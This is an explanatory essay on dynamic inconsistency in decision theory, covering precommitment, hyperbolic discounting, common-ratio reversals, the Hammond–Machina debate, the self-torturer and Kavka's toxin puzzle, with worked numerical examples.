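# Precommitment and Changing One's Decision Without New Information

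## What it means to change a decision without new information

A person sets an alarm for six, meaning to start early, then switches it off at six and goes back to sleep. The sleeper learned nothing new overnight, having known in the evening that the bed would be warm and that six would feel early. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, call this pattern dynamic inconsistency. People normally change their minds because their beliefs have changed. Since the sleeper's beliefs stayed the same, both the explanation for the new decision and any charge that the sleeper is irrational must rest on something else.

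### Trees and plans

A decision tree is the usual way to represent such a problem. Squares stand for choice points, where the agent acts, and circles for chance points, where the agent learns how an uncertain event turned out. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan (or policy) fixes in advance what to do at each choice point the agent may reach. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, liken a plan to instructions clear enough to give someone else without leaving any doubt about what to do at any point.

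Their example is a firm that must decide whether to make a product. If it does, it learns whether the unit cost is high or low, then chooses between marketing the product and selling the design, still not knowing whether the market is big or small. The figures here are made-up utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the firm, and every chance is even. Not making the product is worth 30. If the cost is high, marketing brings 40 in a big market and −20 in a small one, while selling the design brings a safe 15. If the cost is low, marketing brings 100 in a big market and 20 in a small one, while selling the design brings 30.

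The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Marketing therefore has an expected utility of 10 after a high cost, which is less than the safe 15, and 60 after a low cost, which is more than 30. The best plan is to make the product, then sell the design if the cost is high and market the product if it is low. This plan has an expected utility of 37.5 (half of 15 plus half of 60), which is more than the 30 from doing nothing.

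The firm chooses its plan at the planning stage, before it knows the cost. The action stage comes when the firm knows the cost and the planned act is due. For the sleeper, the planning stage is the evening and the action stage is six in the morning. A reversal occurs when the agent, at the action stage, judges an act other than the planned one to be best, even though the plan already provided for everything the agent has learned since.

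### When information counts as new

That last condition needs care because agents almost always learn something between planning and acting, though in the simplest case they do not. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student with an exam in two days who can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. A student who decides to study tomorrow, then puts it off again when tomorrow comes, may have learned nothing new about the exam. A day has passed, but the student knew it would. The alarm clock is another example of this simplest case.

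In other cases the agent does learn something, but the plan already covered it. Suppose the firm discovers that the cost is high, and its plan was not to go to market in that case. If it goes to market anyway, on the same figures, it reverses its decision even though it knows more than it did when it planned. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives an everyday example. On Tuesday someone decides that if they buy whisky on sale the next day and feel extremely tempted to drink it before the weekend, they still should not. On Wednesday they buy it, feel tempted and drink it. This is also a reversal, because Tuesday's plan already covered the temptation.

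People may also receive information their plan made no provision for. A smoker who thinks the habit worth the money learns that it causes lung cancer and changes their mind; the LessWrong Wiki rightly lists this as a non-example. (If the smoker had decided in advance to quit on hearing such news, quitting would simply carry out the plan.) Sometimes the new information adds branches to the decision tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, gives the example of an agency weighing the costs and benefits of deepening a village well. After completing its first analysis, the agency may realise that a deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, and that it ought to consider a groundwater survey, an option absent from the original tree. How a rational agent should adjust its probabilities when it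 becomes aware of new possibilities is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* surveys the debate under the heading of unawareness. Even without settling that dispute, we can see why the agency might drop its plan, and doing so would be ordinary revision.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has changed a decision without new information. Suppose a person decides in the evening to get up at six. If they wake with a fever, they have learned something new, and perhaps they have too if waking at six feels far worse than they expected. Whether staying in bed then reverses the decision depends on what the plan allowed for, and people seldom plan in that much detail.

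### The commitment test

A cleaner criterion comes from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in decision theory: an agent is dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to fix its choice early, it would in some cases strictly prefer a choice other than the one it makes at the time. The sleeper would, in the evening, accept an alarm that nobody could silence until the sleeper got up, but would pay to be rid of it in the morning.

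The offer in this test has to cover a whole plan, including its conditions. If the firm had to commit to the same marketing decision for both possible costs, it could get at most 35, by going to market regardless, so it would sensibly prefer to wait for the cost figures. Preferring to wait is consistent here, because the firm would gladly commit in advance to the conditional plan worth 37.5.

The word "strictly" also matters, because choices over time can go badly without any reversal of judgment. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes John Broome's reading of the story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice Isaac and might turn back at the foot of the mountain. Suppose that obedience to God and the life of a son are values too different to weigh against each other, so that neither act is better and they are not equal either. Turning back then leaves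 Abraham worse off than if he had never set out, since he has already damaged his son's trust. But he has not reversed a judgment, because if he had been asked at home to decide what he would do at the foot of the mountain, he would have had no strict preference.

### Consistency and separability

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at each point the plan reaches. Separability is the different requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not on past risks or abandoned branches. Economists often call this consequentialism, which is confusing because the moral theory of that name is different.

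Agents who maximise expected utility satisfy both. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives the reason in one line of algebra. Write e for the detailed ways things may turn out, c(e) for the outcome the plan yields in each, u for utility, and A for the events the agent may learn about along the way. Then

Σ P(e) u(c(e)) = Σ P(A) × [ Σ P(e | A) u(c(e)) ],

where the sum inside the brackets runs only over the ways things may turn out within A. The left side is the value of the plan at the planning stage. Each bracket is the value of what remains of the plan once the agent has learned A and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Nothing outside A appears in the bracket, which is separability. And because the total rises whenever a bracket rises, the continuation that looks best after A is the one the best plan already contained, which is dynamic consistency.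 In the firm's case the brackets are 15 and 60. An agent like this can solve a tree backwards, settling the last choices first and putting their values in place of the branches, and it will arrive at the same plan as if it had compared all the plans at the outset.

With other preferences, one of the two properties can hold without the other. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss an official who has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. The official does not mind which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it over directly, because a toss gives both a chance. If each toss carries a fee too small to outweigh the wish to be fair, and at most two tosses are allowed, the best plan at the planning stage is to toss once and abide by the result, because tossing twice gives Robbie and Bobbie the same even chances but costs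 an extra fee.

The coin lands heads, for Bobbie. If the official looks only at what can still happen, the options are to give the good to Bobbie, give it to Robbie, or pay for a toss. Someone with the official's values who came fresh to these options would toss, so the official tosses again. The decision tree is tiny and the result was no surprise, yet the official abandons the plan whichever way the coin lands. To keep to the plan, the official has to reason that Bobbie may have the good now because Robbie has already had a fair chance of it. But that chance lies on a branch of the tree that is now closed, and separability excludes facts about closed branches.

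One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. "Bobbie gets it after a fair draw" and "Bobbie gets it because the official said so" are then different outcomes, and the official can prefer the first without considering what happened earlier. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing expected utility theory generally, points out a drawback. If any feature of the agent's situation can be part of an outcome's description, almost any pattern of choice counts as consistent, and the theory no longer rules out much.

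The exam case shows the same tension without a coin. Halpern and Leung consider agents who try to minimise regret, the gap between what they get and the most they could have got had they known the true state of the world. A student who measures regret only against the plans still open can end up procrastinating. Halpern and Leung prove that if the comparison also includes forgone plans, and no information arrives, the agent does not reverse its decisions. As in the coin case, the agent achieves this consistency by giving up separability.

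### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose later judgments will not match its plan can approach the action stage in several ways.

- The naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without foreseeing the departure from it: the clock goes on the bedside table, and at six a hand comes out and silences it.
- The sophisticated chooser predicts the later choice and picks the best plan that will in fact go through, which may mean setting the alarm for eight or putting the clock at the far end of the room.
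- The resolute chooser gets up at six because that was the plan, with the clock within reach.

Moving the clock is a precommitment, an earlier step that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Whether the sleeper is then consistent depends on the definition. Bradley and Stefánsson define consistency by whether agents implement their plans, so they would call the sleeper who crosses the room and stays up consistent. Hammond goes further and argues that if a theory describes only what the agent chooses at each point, with no separate record of intentions, planned and actual behaviour cannot differ, so consistency holds by construction. On the definition used here, the sleeper is still inconsistent because their judgments conflict. In the evening they would have preferred to get up without having to cross the room, but at six they would rather stay in bed.

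### What changes when information does not

So far the tree has supplied the probability of each outcome given each act. Decision theorists also disagree about what those probabilities should represent. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. It treats the act as an intervention from outside, so the act doesn't count as evidence about what led to it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. It weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, whether or not the act causes it.

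CDT and EDT agree about the firm but disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem, where somebody has already acted on a prediction of the choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, separates this dispute from the questions of how to score a gamble and how choices made before information arrives should relate to choices made after it. Settling the dispute between CDT and EDT does not settle the last question, because both theories pick the best act by the beliefs the agent holds when acting. LessWrong describes a case in which an agent following either theory refuses a deal that it would earlier have seen the value of accepting.

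Jaffray's equation works only if certain things stay the same between the two stages, so a change in any of them could lead to a reversal. One is how the agent values outcomes. The sleeper values an early start relative to an extra hour in bed differently in the evening and at six, even though the outcomes themselves are the same. On the standard account, people discount future rewards along curves that can cross as the nearer reward approaches. The official's reversal also involves a change in how outcomes are valued, since giving the good to Bobbie outright looks different once the toss is over.

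What the act can still affect may also change. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that is unpleasant but does no lasting harm. By the afternoon, the person's tastes and the expected illness are the same as before, but the money has already been either paid or withheld, so drinking the toxin can no longer affect whether they get it.

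The remaining possibility is that the agent loses track of where it is in the decision tree. Halpern and Leung, like most writers on the subject, assume that agents remember their own past moves. They also require a plan to prescribe the same act throughout an information set, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. If agents can forget their past moves, one information set can contain an earlier and a later point on the same path, as it does for an absent-minded driver who cannot tell which of two exits is coming up. Such an agent may know the whole tree and still need a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when it is, and that belief can differ between when it plans and when it acts.

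## How the weighing of time and risk produces reversals

Impatience is the most familiar reason for dropping a plan, but only some kinds of impatience produce reversals. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) worked out which kinds do. The consumer in his model has a fixed stock to use up over a known period, faces no uncertainty, and correctly predicts all future desires and means. Strotz asked whether this consumer, free to reconsider at any date, would keep to the plan that looked best at the start.

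### Discount rates that keep a plan and rates that break it

A future pleasure may matter more or less to someone because of its calendar date or because of its distance from the present. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is the drinker's birthday, the weight he gives the champagne stays the same all year. If distance matters, the weight changes, and probably rises, as the day approaches. Only distance can lead him to change his plan, because it shrinks as he waits and the calendar date does not change.

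Seen from day τ, the value of a plan that provides consumption C(t) on each day t is

Σ λ(t − τ) u(C(t)),

where u is the utility of a day's consumption and λ, the discount function, gives each day a weight according to its distance from the present. (Strotz treats time as continuous and writes an integral.) The best plan spreads the stock so that the last unit adds the same weighted utility on every day. When the present moves on by a day, all the remaining days come closer and their weights change. If the weights all change in the same proportion, the plan remains the best one, because multiplying every term by the same number leaves the ranking of plans as it was. Strotz proved that this holds at every date only when λ(t) = k^t, so that each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor k. Economists call this exponential discounting.

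If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights given to each day. An exponential consumer with k = 1/2 gives three successive days the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and divides 70 units into 40, 20 and 10. On the second day 30 units remain, the weights of the two days left are 1 and 1/2, and the best division is still 20 and 10. Another consumer uses the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and plans to divide 110 units into 60, 30 and 20. On the second day 50 units remain and the weights are again 1 and 1/2, so the best division is now about 33 and 17. This consumer moves about 3 units from the third day to the second, and Strotz calls people who keep doing this without foreseeing it spendthrifts. The exponential consumer keeps to the plan despite initially giving the third day less weight.

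The weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 lie on a hyperbola. Psychologists often describe the value of a delayed reward as A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k (not the same constant as Strotz's) measures impatience. In one example, k is 1 per day and the choice is between 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 12.

| Viewed from | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 150 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
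| Day 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Day 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Day 9 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 50 |

Suppose an agent can receive 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 12, and values each reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. The agent prefers the larger reward until day 7, when the two values are equal, and prefers the smaller one after that. The preference reverses because the extra two days raise the divisor only from 11 to 13 on day 0, but from 1 to 3 on day 10. An exponential discounter, who multiplies a reward's value by k for each day of delay, compares 100 with 150k² on every day up to day 10, so one with k above about 0.82 plans to wait and then does wait.

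Strotz suspected that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future and that upbringing teaches them to plan with a constant discount rate. His evidence was anecdotal. One example, hire-purchase deals with nothing to pay for two months, is weak because any impatient person likes to pay later, including an exponential discounter. Repeated resolutions to start saving next month are better evidence, because a consistent person who judged next month the right time to start would do so when it came. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later experiments on humans and other animals that suggest their discount curves cross.

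Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a person who looks ahead properly must be time inconsistent, and so does not discount exponentially. Such a person, they claim, cares about their overall well-being in every future period, and that well-being already includes looking forward to later periods. Suppose, for example, that well-being on any day is that day's utility plus half of the next day's well-being plus a quarter of the well-being of the day after. From day 0, day 2's utility counts once directly, with weight 1/4, and again through day 1's well-being, with weight 1/2 × 1/2. Its total weight is therefore 1/2, the same as day 1's. But once day 1 arrives, day 1's utility has weight 1 and day 2's only 1/2. Offered 10 units of utility on day 1 or 15 on day 2, the person prefers on day 0 to wait, by 7.5 to 5, but on day 1 prefers not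 to, by 10 to 7.5. To avoid this reversal, the person would have to care directly only about the next day's well-being, and it is hard to see why foresight should stop there.

People also seem to give less weight to pleasures and pains that are already over. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo can have a long massage soon or a shorter one later. If he takes the long one, then after it ends but before the short one would have begun, he will wish he had chosen the short one. He has learned nothing new, and his preference has reversed simply because the long massage is now in the past. It is too late to act on the new preference, so he is left with regret, or with a lifetime of smaller pleasures if he tries to avoid the regret by always choosing the later option.

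### A gamble planned and then abandoned

Attitudes to risk can produce a reversal even when the agent does not discount the future. For example, an agent may prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Decision theorists call this the common-ratio pattern because dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives those in the second.

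Someone who maximises expected utility cannot prefer both a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four shows that 0.8 × u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first preference.

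Other theories allow the pattern by letting the agent weight probabilities unevenly. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, uses a pair of functions that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a weighting curve turns an 80% chance into a weight of 0.61, a 25% chance into 0.29 and a 20% chance into 0.26. These functions reproduce both preferences:

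| Prospect | Value |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 386 |

Lowering a probability from 100% to 80% reduces its weight by 39%, while lowering it from 25% to 20%, the same proportional drop, reduces its weight by only about 10%. In the next case, the agent faces the choice in two stages.

```
○─── 75% ─── nothing
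│
└─── 25% ─── □─── safe ───── 3,000
             │
             └─── gamble ─── ○─── 80% ─── 4,000
                             │
                             └─── 20% ─── nothing
```

At the planning stage, a plan to gamble offers a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of 4,000, and a plan to play safe offers a 25% chance of 3,000. The agent prefers the plan to gamble. If the first draw goes well, the agent faces a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and now takes the 3,000. The agent has learned only that the first draw went well, and the plan already specified what to do in that case.

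An agent who foresees this reversal has a reason to avoid information. It now wants to gamble, and would do so if it had to choose before hearing the result of the first draw, but it will choose the safe option if it hears the result first. It would therefore pay not to be told. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) lists this aversion to free information among the problems that dynamic inconsistency can cause, along with exploitation by a series of trades.

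### Three principles and the cost of dropping each

The calculation above relied on the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that a gamble in several stages is worth the same as a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Under this principle, a 25% chance of an 80% chance counts as a 20% chance, which makes gambling the best plan. If the agent is dynamically consistent, they will still prefer to gamble when they reach the square. But separability requires comparing the options at the square as though there had been no first draw, and in that comparison the agent prefers the 3,000. An agent with common-ratio preferences must therefore violate at least one of these principles.

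Under the independence axiom, an agent who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. The common-ratio pattern violates this axiom because mixing a three-quarters chance of nothing into both options reverses the preference. Etchart-Vincent sets out the general theorem for agents who rank all lotteries and whose rankings have no sudden jumps. If such an agent accepts reduction and separability, it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence.

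Someone who wants to keep common-ratio preferences can give up dynamic consistency. A naive chooser then plans to gamble but ends up playing safe. A sophisticated chooser knows that they would take the 3,000 at the square, so they never plan to gamble. Judged from the planning stage, they are worse off, because they settle for a prospect worth 334 when one worth 386 was formally available.

An agent can instead give up reduction and evaluate the tree from the end backwards, without multiplying the probabilities together. On the same functions, the gamble is worth 898 at the square, which becomes 261 when weighted by 0.29 for the first draw. The same calculation gives 334 for the safe option. Playing safe is now the best plan from the start, and the agent carries it out. But the agent values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 386 when it comes in one draw and at 261 when it comes in two, though the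 money and the overall odds are the same. Etchart-Vincent notes that real people often treat staged gambles differently, which supports this approach as a description of behaviour. It is harder to accept as advice, because it makes the number of draws matter for its own sake and complicates the calculation of probabilities in a tree.

An agent that gives up separability keeps the gamble. At the square it still counts the three-quarters chance of getting nothing, even though that risk has passed, so it compares 386 with 334, as it did at the start. Wakker calls this the most common response among theorists and says its main drawback is intractability, because a current decision may depend on everything that could have happened in the past but did not.

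Wakker also shows that such an agent must keep in mind more than past risks. In his example, a coin toss leads to one of two choice points. The first, which the agent does not reach, offers an even chance of $100 or a sure $40. The second, which it does reach, offers the same options plus an even chance of $112. The best overall plan is to take the $100 gamble at the first point and the $112 gamble at the second. Now suppose that the $112 gamble was never on offer. Whether the agent should then take the $100 gamble or the sure $40 at the second point depends on what it would have done at the first. If it would still have gambled at the first, gambling at the second is slightly better (24.2 against 23.9). If it can revise that part of the plan too, the best policy is to take $40 at both points, which guarantees $40 and scores 25.7. Wakker argues for the revision. He admits that readers who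 find it absurd for a choice the agent never faced to settle a real one may take his result as a criticism of the whole approach.

Economists often want to describe how patient someone is separately from how cautious they are, and to allow for people who do not care whether they learn the outcome of a gamble early or late. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that standard models cannot in general do both and also maintain time consistency.

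### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond thinks that common-ratio preferences are what should go. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates an argument that he first published in 1988. It concerns a rule that names the acceptable acts at every choice point, and it has three axioms:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every possible finite decision tree.
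- **Consistency in subtrees.** The rule names the same acts at a choice point whether that point belongs to a larger tree or is the start of a tree of its own. Despite its name, this axiom is closer to separability than to dynamic consistency.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, the rule leads to the same distributions in both, whatever their shapes.

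The common-ratio case shows how the independence axiom follows. Suppose that in a second tree, the agent chooses at the outset between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In a fresh choice, the agent takes 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, so by consistency in subtrees it also takes the 3,000 at the square in the first tree. This gives it a 25% chance of 3,000 as seen from the start. The second tree offers the same two distributions, so by consequentialism the agent must take the 25% chance of 3,000 there too, but an agent with common-ratio preferences takes the 20% chance of 4,000. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries and any third lottery mixed into both, which gives the independence axiom.

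Hammond also proves that the agent's choices must follow a single complete and transitive ranking. The three axioms do not imply all of expected utility theory, because they permit an agent who ranks options by the probability of the best outcome and considers the probability of the second-best only to break ties. Ruling out such an agent requires a further axiom that excludes abrupt changes in behaviour as probabilities vary.

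Hammond regards consistency in subtrees as almost a tautology. He argues that someone who has reached a choice point faces only the rest of the decision tree, so an earlier recommendation to act differently no longer applies. If an earlier resolution does matter, whether the agent kept it should be counted among the consequences. He says the same about anything else an opponent might think the theory ignores.

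Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the step that treats the rest of the tree as a new problem. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he calls that step consequentialism, which is easily confused with Hammond's axiom of the same name. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, equates Machina's term with what the philosopher Edward McClennen calls separability. Machina argues that a risk can remain relevant after someone has borne it. Anyone who applies separability to an agent whose preferences were never separable replaces those preferences partway through the tree and then blames the agent for the inconsistency. If the agent at the square keeps its original preferences, it evaluates the 3,000 as part of a prospect that might have yielded nothing, and it gambles as planned.

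Machina's best-known example has the same structure as the case of the official with one good to give away. A mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, and her daughter Abigail wins. In Wakker's retelling, her son Benjamin then suggests another toss, and the mother can answer that he has had his chance. Benjamin's argument works only if everyone forgets the first toss, and Machina thinks critics of non-separable preferences reason the same way.

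The reply is stronger for the mother than for the gambler. The first toss gave Benjamin a fair chance, and most people would agree that this bears on what he can now ask for. It is less clear that the risk the gambler escaped should bear on a later choice. Two people with the same wealth and needs might each be offered 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, when one of them has just survived a three-quarters chance of getting nothing. Machina's account allows them to choose differently for that reason alone. It shows that a person with common-ratio preferences can keep to a plan without contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the escaped risk should matter to that person.

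Hammond can accommodate the mother, as he can the official, by describing the outcomes in more detail. He could do the same for a gambler who would feel worse about missing 4,000 after turning down a sure 3,000. The outcomes in the two pairs would then differ, and the preferences would no longer violate independence. Hammond accepts that consequentialism has content only once it is settled what counts as a consequence, and he would rather argue about what should count. If bearing a risk may count, he and Machina disagree less about how people should act than about how to describe the outcomes. Hammond's axioms exclude common-ratio preferences if only money may count, but Machina can fairly ask what justifies that restriction.

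### Going wrong with preferences that never change

In the cases so far, the agent's ranking of the remaining options differed between planning and acting, or would have differed if the agent had not given something up. Choices over time can also go badly when the agent's preferences stay the same, if those preferences lack completeness or transitivity, the two properties derived in Hammond's argument. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* defines completeness as the requirement that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

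Broome's Abraham has incomplete preferences. Philosophers call his options at the foot of the mountain incommensurable because neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to rule out equality with the example of Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. If the two were equally good, adding a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. Kay still does not find the holiday better, so the two are not equally good.

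Abraham's options are similar. Never setting out is better than turning back, but the difference is small compared with the conflict between saving Isaac's life and obeying God, so neither way of saving him is better or worse than the sacrifice. Abraham can therefore set out and then turn back without going against a preference at either step.

Hammond's axioms exclude this agent too. If Abraham were offered all three outcomes at once, he could reasonably choose to stay at home or to go through with the sacrifice, but he would not choose to set out and turn back. If he is offered them in two steps, he may end up turning back. The shape of the decision tree has affected the result, which Hammond's consequentialism forbids. A choice between only two options would not expose the problem. Grilo (2026) observes in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an online discussion of Hammond's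 1988 paper, that someone who cannot compare two options and picks arbitrarily behaves like someone who finds them equally good. Telling these people apart requires a third option that is slightly better than one of the two.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer has preferences that are complete but not transitive. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but the highest ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try out all the settings, then go back to his own and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He always prefers the next setting to the one he is on, since he gets the money and feels no difference. If he acts on this preference every week, he ends up with ten million dollars and in agony, and he would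 give up all the money to be back at 0.

Suppose he decides at the outset to stop at setting 15. When he gets there, he prefers 16, but he also preferred 16 to 15 before he began, so his preference has not changed. He has no best plan to keep to, because whichever stopping point he chooses, he likes a neighbouring one better. Strotz's mechanism, by contrast, can change a person's preference. A smoker who discounts hyperbolically may want, a week ahead, to stop after the tenth cigarette rather than the eleventh, and may want the eleventh only when it is within reach. Both people might talk about having just one more, but asking them about neighbouring stopping points in advance would help to tell them apart.

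The self-torturer's preferences may be unreasonable. If a thousand steps add up to agony, some of them must make a difference, even if he cannot detect it by comparing adjacent settings. Settings 40 and 41 may feel the same when he tries them in turn, yet 41 may feel different from 0 while 40 does not. He can try every setting each week, so he could discover this and count it as a reason not to move from 40 to 41. That would not by itself tell him where to stop, because $10,000 may still seem worth such a slight change. Chrisoula Andreou, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, proposes that he should also judge each setting on its own. He can regard some settings as acceptable and others as unacceptable, which gives him a reason to stop somewhere in the acceptable range even though he would always prefer the next setting up.

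## Rewards for an intention or a predicted choice

The self-torturer earns his money by moving up a setting. In other cases, a person gains by forming an intention to do something, and actually doing it only leaves them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these autonomous benefit cases. In closely related cases, the gain comes from someone else's prediction of what the person will choose.

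These cases can produce reversals even in agents who maximise expected utility and do not discount the future. Jaffray's algebra does not rule out these reversals, because it assumes that each event has the same probability whatever the agent plans to do. When somebody rewards a plan, the plan changes those probabilities.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers a person a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day. At midnight, a scanner examines the person's brain. If it finds an intention to drink the toxin the next afternoon, the money will be in their bank account by ten in the morning. They are then free to change their mind, and they keep the money whether or not they drink the toxin.

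Kavka describes someone who discovers over the evening that the offer is hard to take up, even though most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. This person first plans to form the intention, collect the money and not drink the toxin. But someone who expects at midnight not to drink the toxin does not intend to drink it, and at most intends to have that intention.

They next consider actually drinking, since the money is worth the illness. But by the afternoon, drinking can no longer affect whether they get the money, so they can already see that they will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. They therefore expect not to drink, which returns them to the first idea.

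The billionaire's contract forbids the kinds of outside pressure that would solve the problem, such as promising to drink, signing over all one's assets to the political party one likes least if one doesn't drink, or hiring a hitman to kill one in that case. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The person can't persuade themselves that drinking and winning go together, because nobody has received the offer before (or, in Kavka's alternative, past winners drank less often than past losers). As midnight approaches, they grit their teeth and repeat that they will drink the toxin, but this doesn't give them the intention, because ordering oneself to drink is different from intending to drink.

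Suppose that a day of illness is as bad as losing 1,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 999,000. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth the full 1,000,000, but nobody can plan on that, because planning not to drink rules out intending to drink. Planning not to drink is worth 0, so the best available plan is to drink. In the afternoon, however, not drinking is better by 1,000, whether or not the money has arrived. A clear-headed agent foresees this, never manages to adopt the plan, and gets nothing. The agent is inconsistent by the commitment test because, if the contract allowed it, they would pay for the hitman in the evening and pay to call him off the next afternoon.

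Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting. People cannot intend whatever they like, because reasons constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

Philosophers still disagree about why a person can't form the intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reviews several answers. The strictest is that only reasons for doing something can lead a person to intend it. That seems too strict, because people sometimes settle a question early just to stop thinking about it and concentrate on something else. Kavka's view is weaker. As Rudy-Hiller interprets it, nobody can intend an act they believe they will have no good reason to perform.

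The philosopher Alfred Mele offered a counterexample to this weaker view. A curse makes a man called Ted drink any vial of toxin he finds, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions last unless he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. Ted can form the intention at midnight and win the million, although he will have no good reason to drink. Mele concludes that the real obstacle for everyone else is their belief that they will not even try to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller traces that belief to another belief, that they will have no motive that could explain drinking it intentionally.

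Kavka, Mele and Rudy-Hiller all think the obstacle lies in what the person believes at midnight about the following afternoon, and for the study of plans that agreement matters more than their differences. Someone who superstitiously fears that taking the money without drinking would bring bad luck might well expect to drink, and so might easily form the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people would cope in this way, though they could not consciously plan to.

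The puzzle is also hard to resolve by mathematics alone. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a model to find the best course of action and judged the action it recommended to be irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether drinking is irrational. David Gauthier thinks a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink, while Michael Bratman holds that a person may form the intention only if they expect carrying it out to be rational.

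### Threats and promises

Kavka had made similar points about deterrence in 1978. Someone who hopes to deter an attack intends to retaliate if it comes. The benefit of this intention comes from preventing the attack, but carrying it out may only cause more harm.

LessWrong gives a small example. Alice says that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose the outcomes have these utilities:

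| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does not steal | 0 | 0 |
| Bob steals and Alice lets it go | −10 | 10 |
| Bob steals and Alice hunts him down | −30 | −50 |

If Bob expects Alice to follow through, his best choice is not to steal. If Bob does not steal, Alice loses nothing by having a policy of following through, and she cannot gain by changing it. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

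This equilibrium depends on what Alice would do after a theft that never happens. Many game theorists therefore require subgame perfection, which means that the players' strategies must also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts that play never reaches. In the part that begins just after Bob steals, only Alice moves, and she gets −10 if she lets it go and −30 if she hunts him down. Carrying out the threat is worse for her, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. If Bob works this out, he steals, and Alice ends up with −10 instead of 0.

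At the planning stage, Alice would like to be someone who follows through, even if the threat sometimes fails. If Bob would still steal with probability q, following through has an expected utility of −30q, which is better than −10 as long as q is below one third. After a theft, she would rather let it go. She has learned that Bob stole, but her plan already covered that event. The example assumes that nobody else is watching and that Alice will not meet Bob again. Otherwise, hunting him down might deter later thefts, which would give her an ordinary reason to do it.

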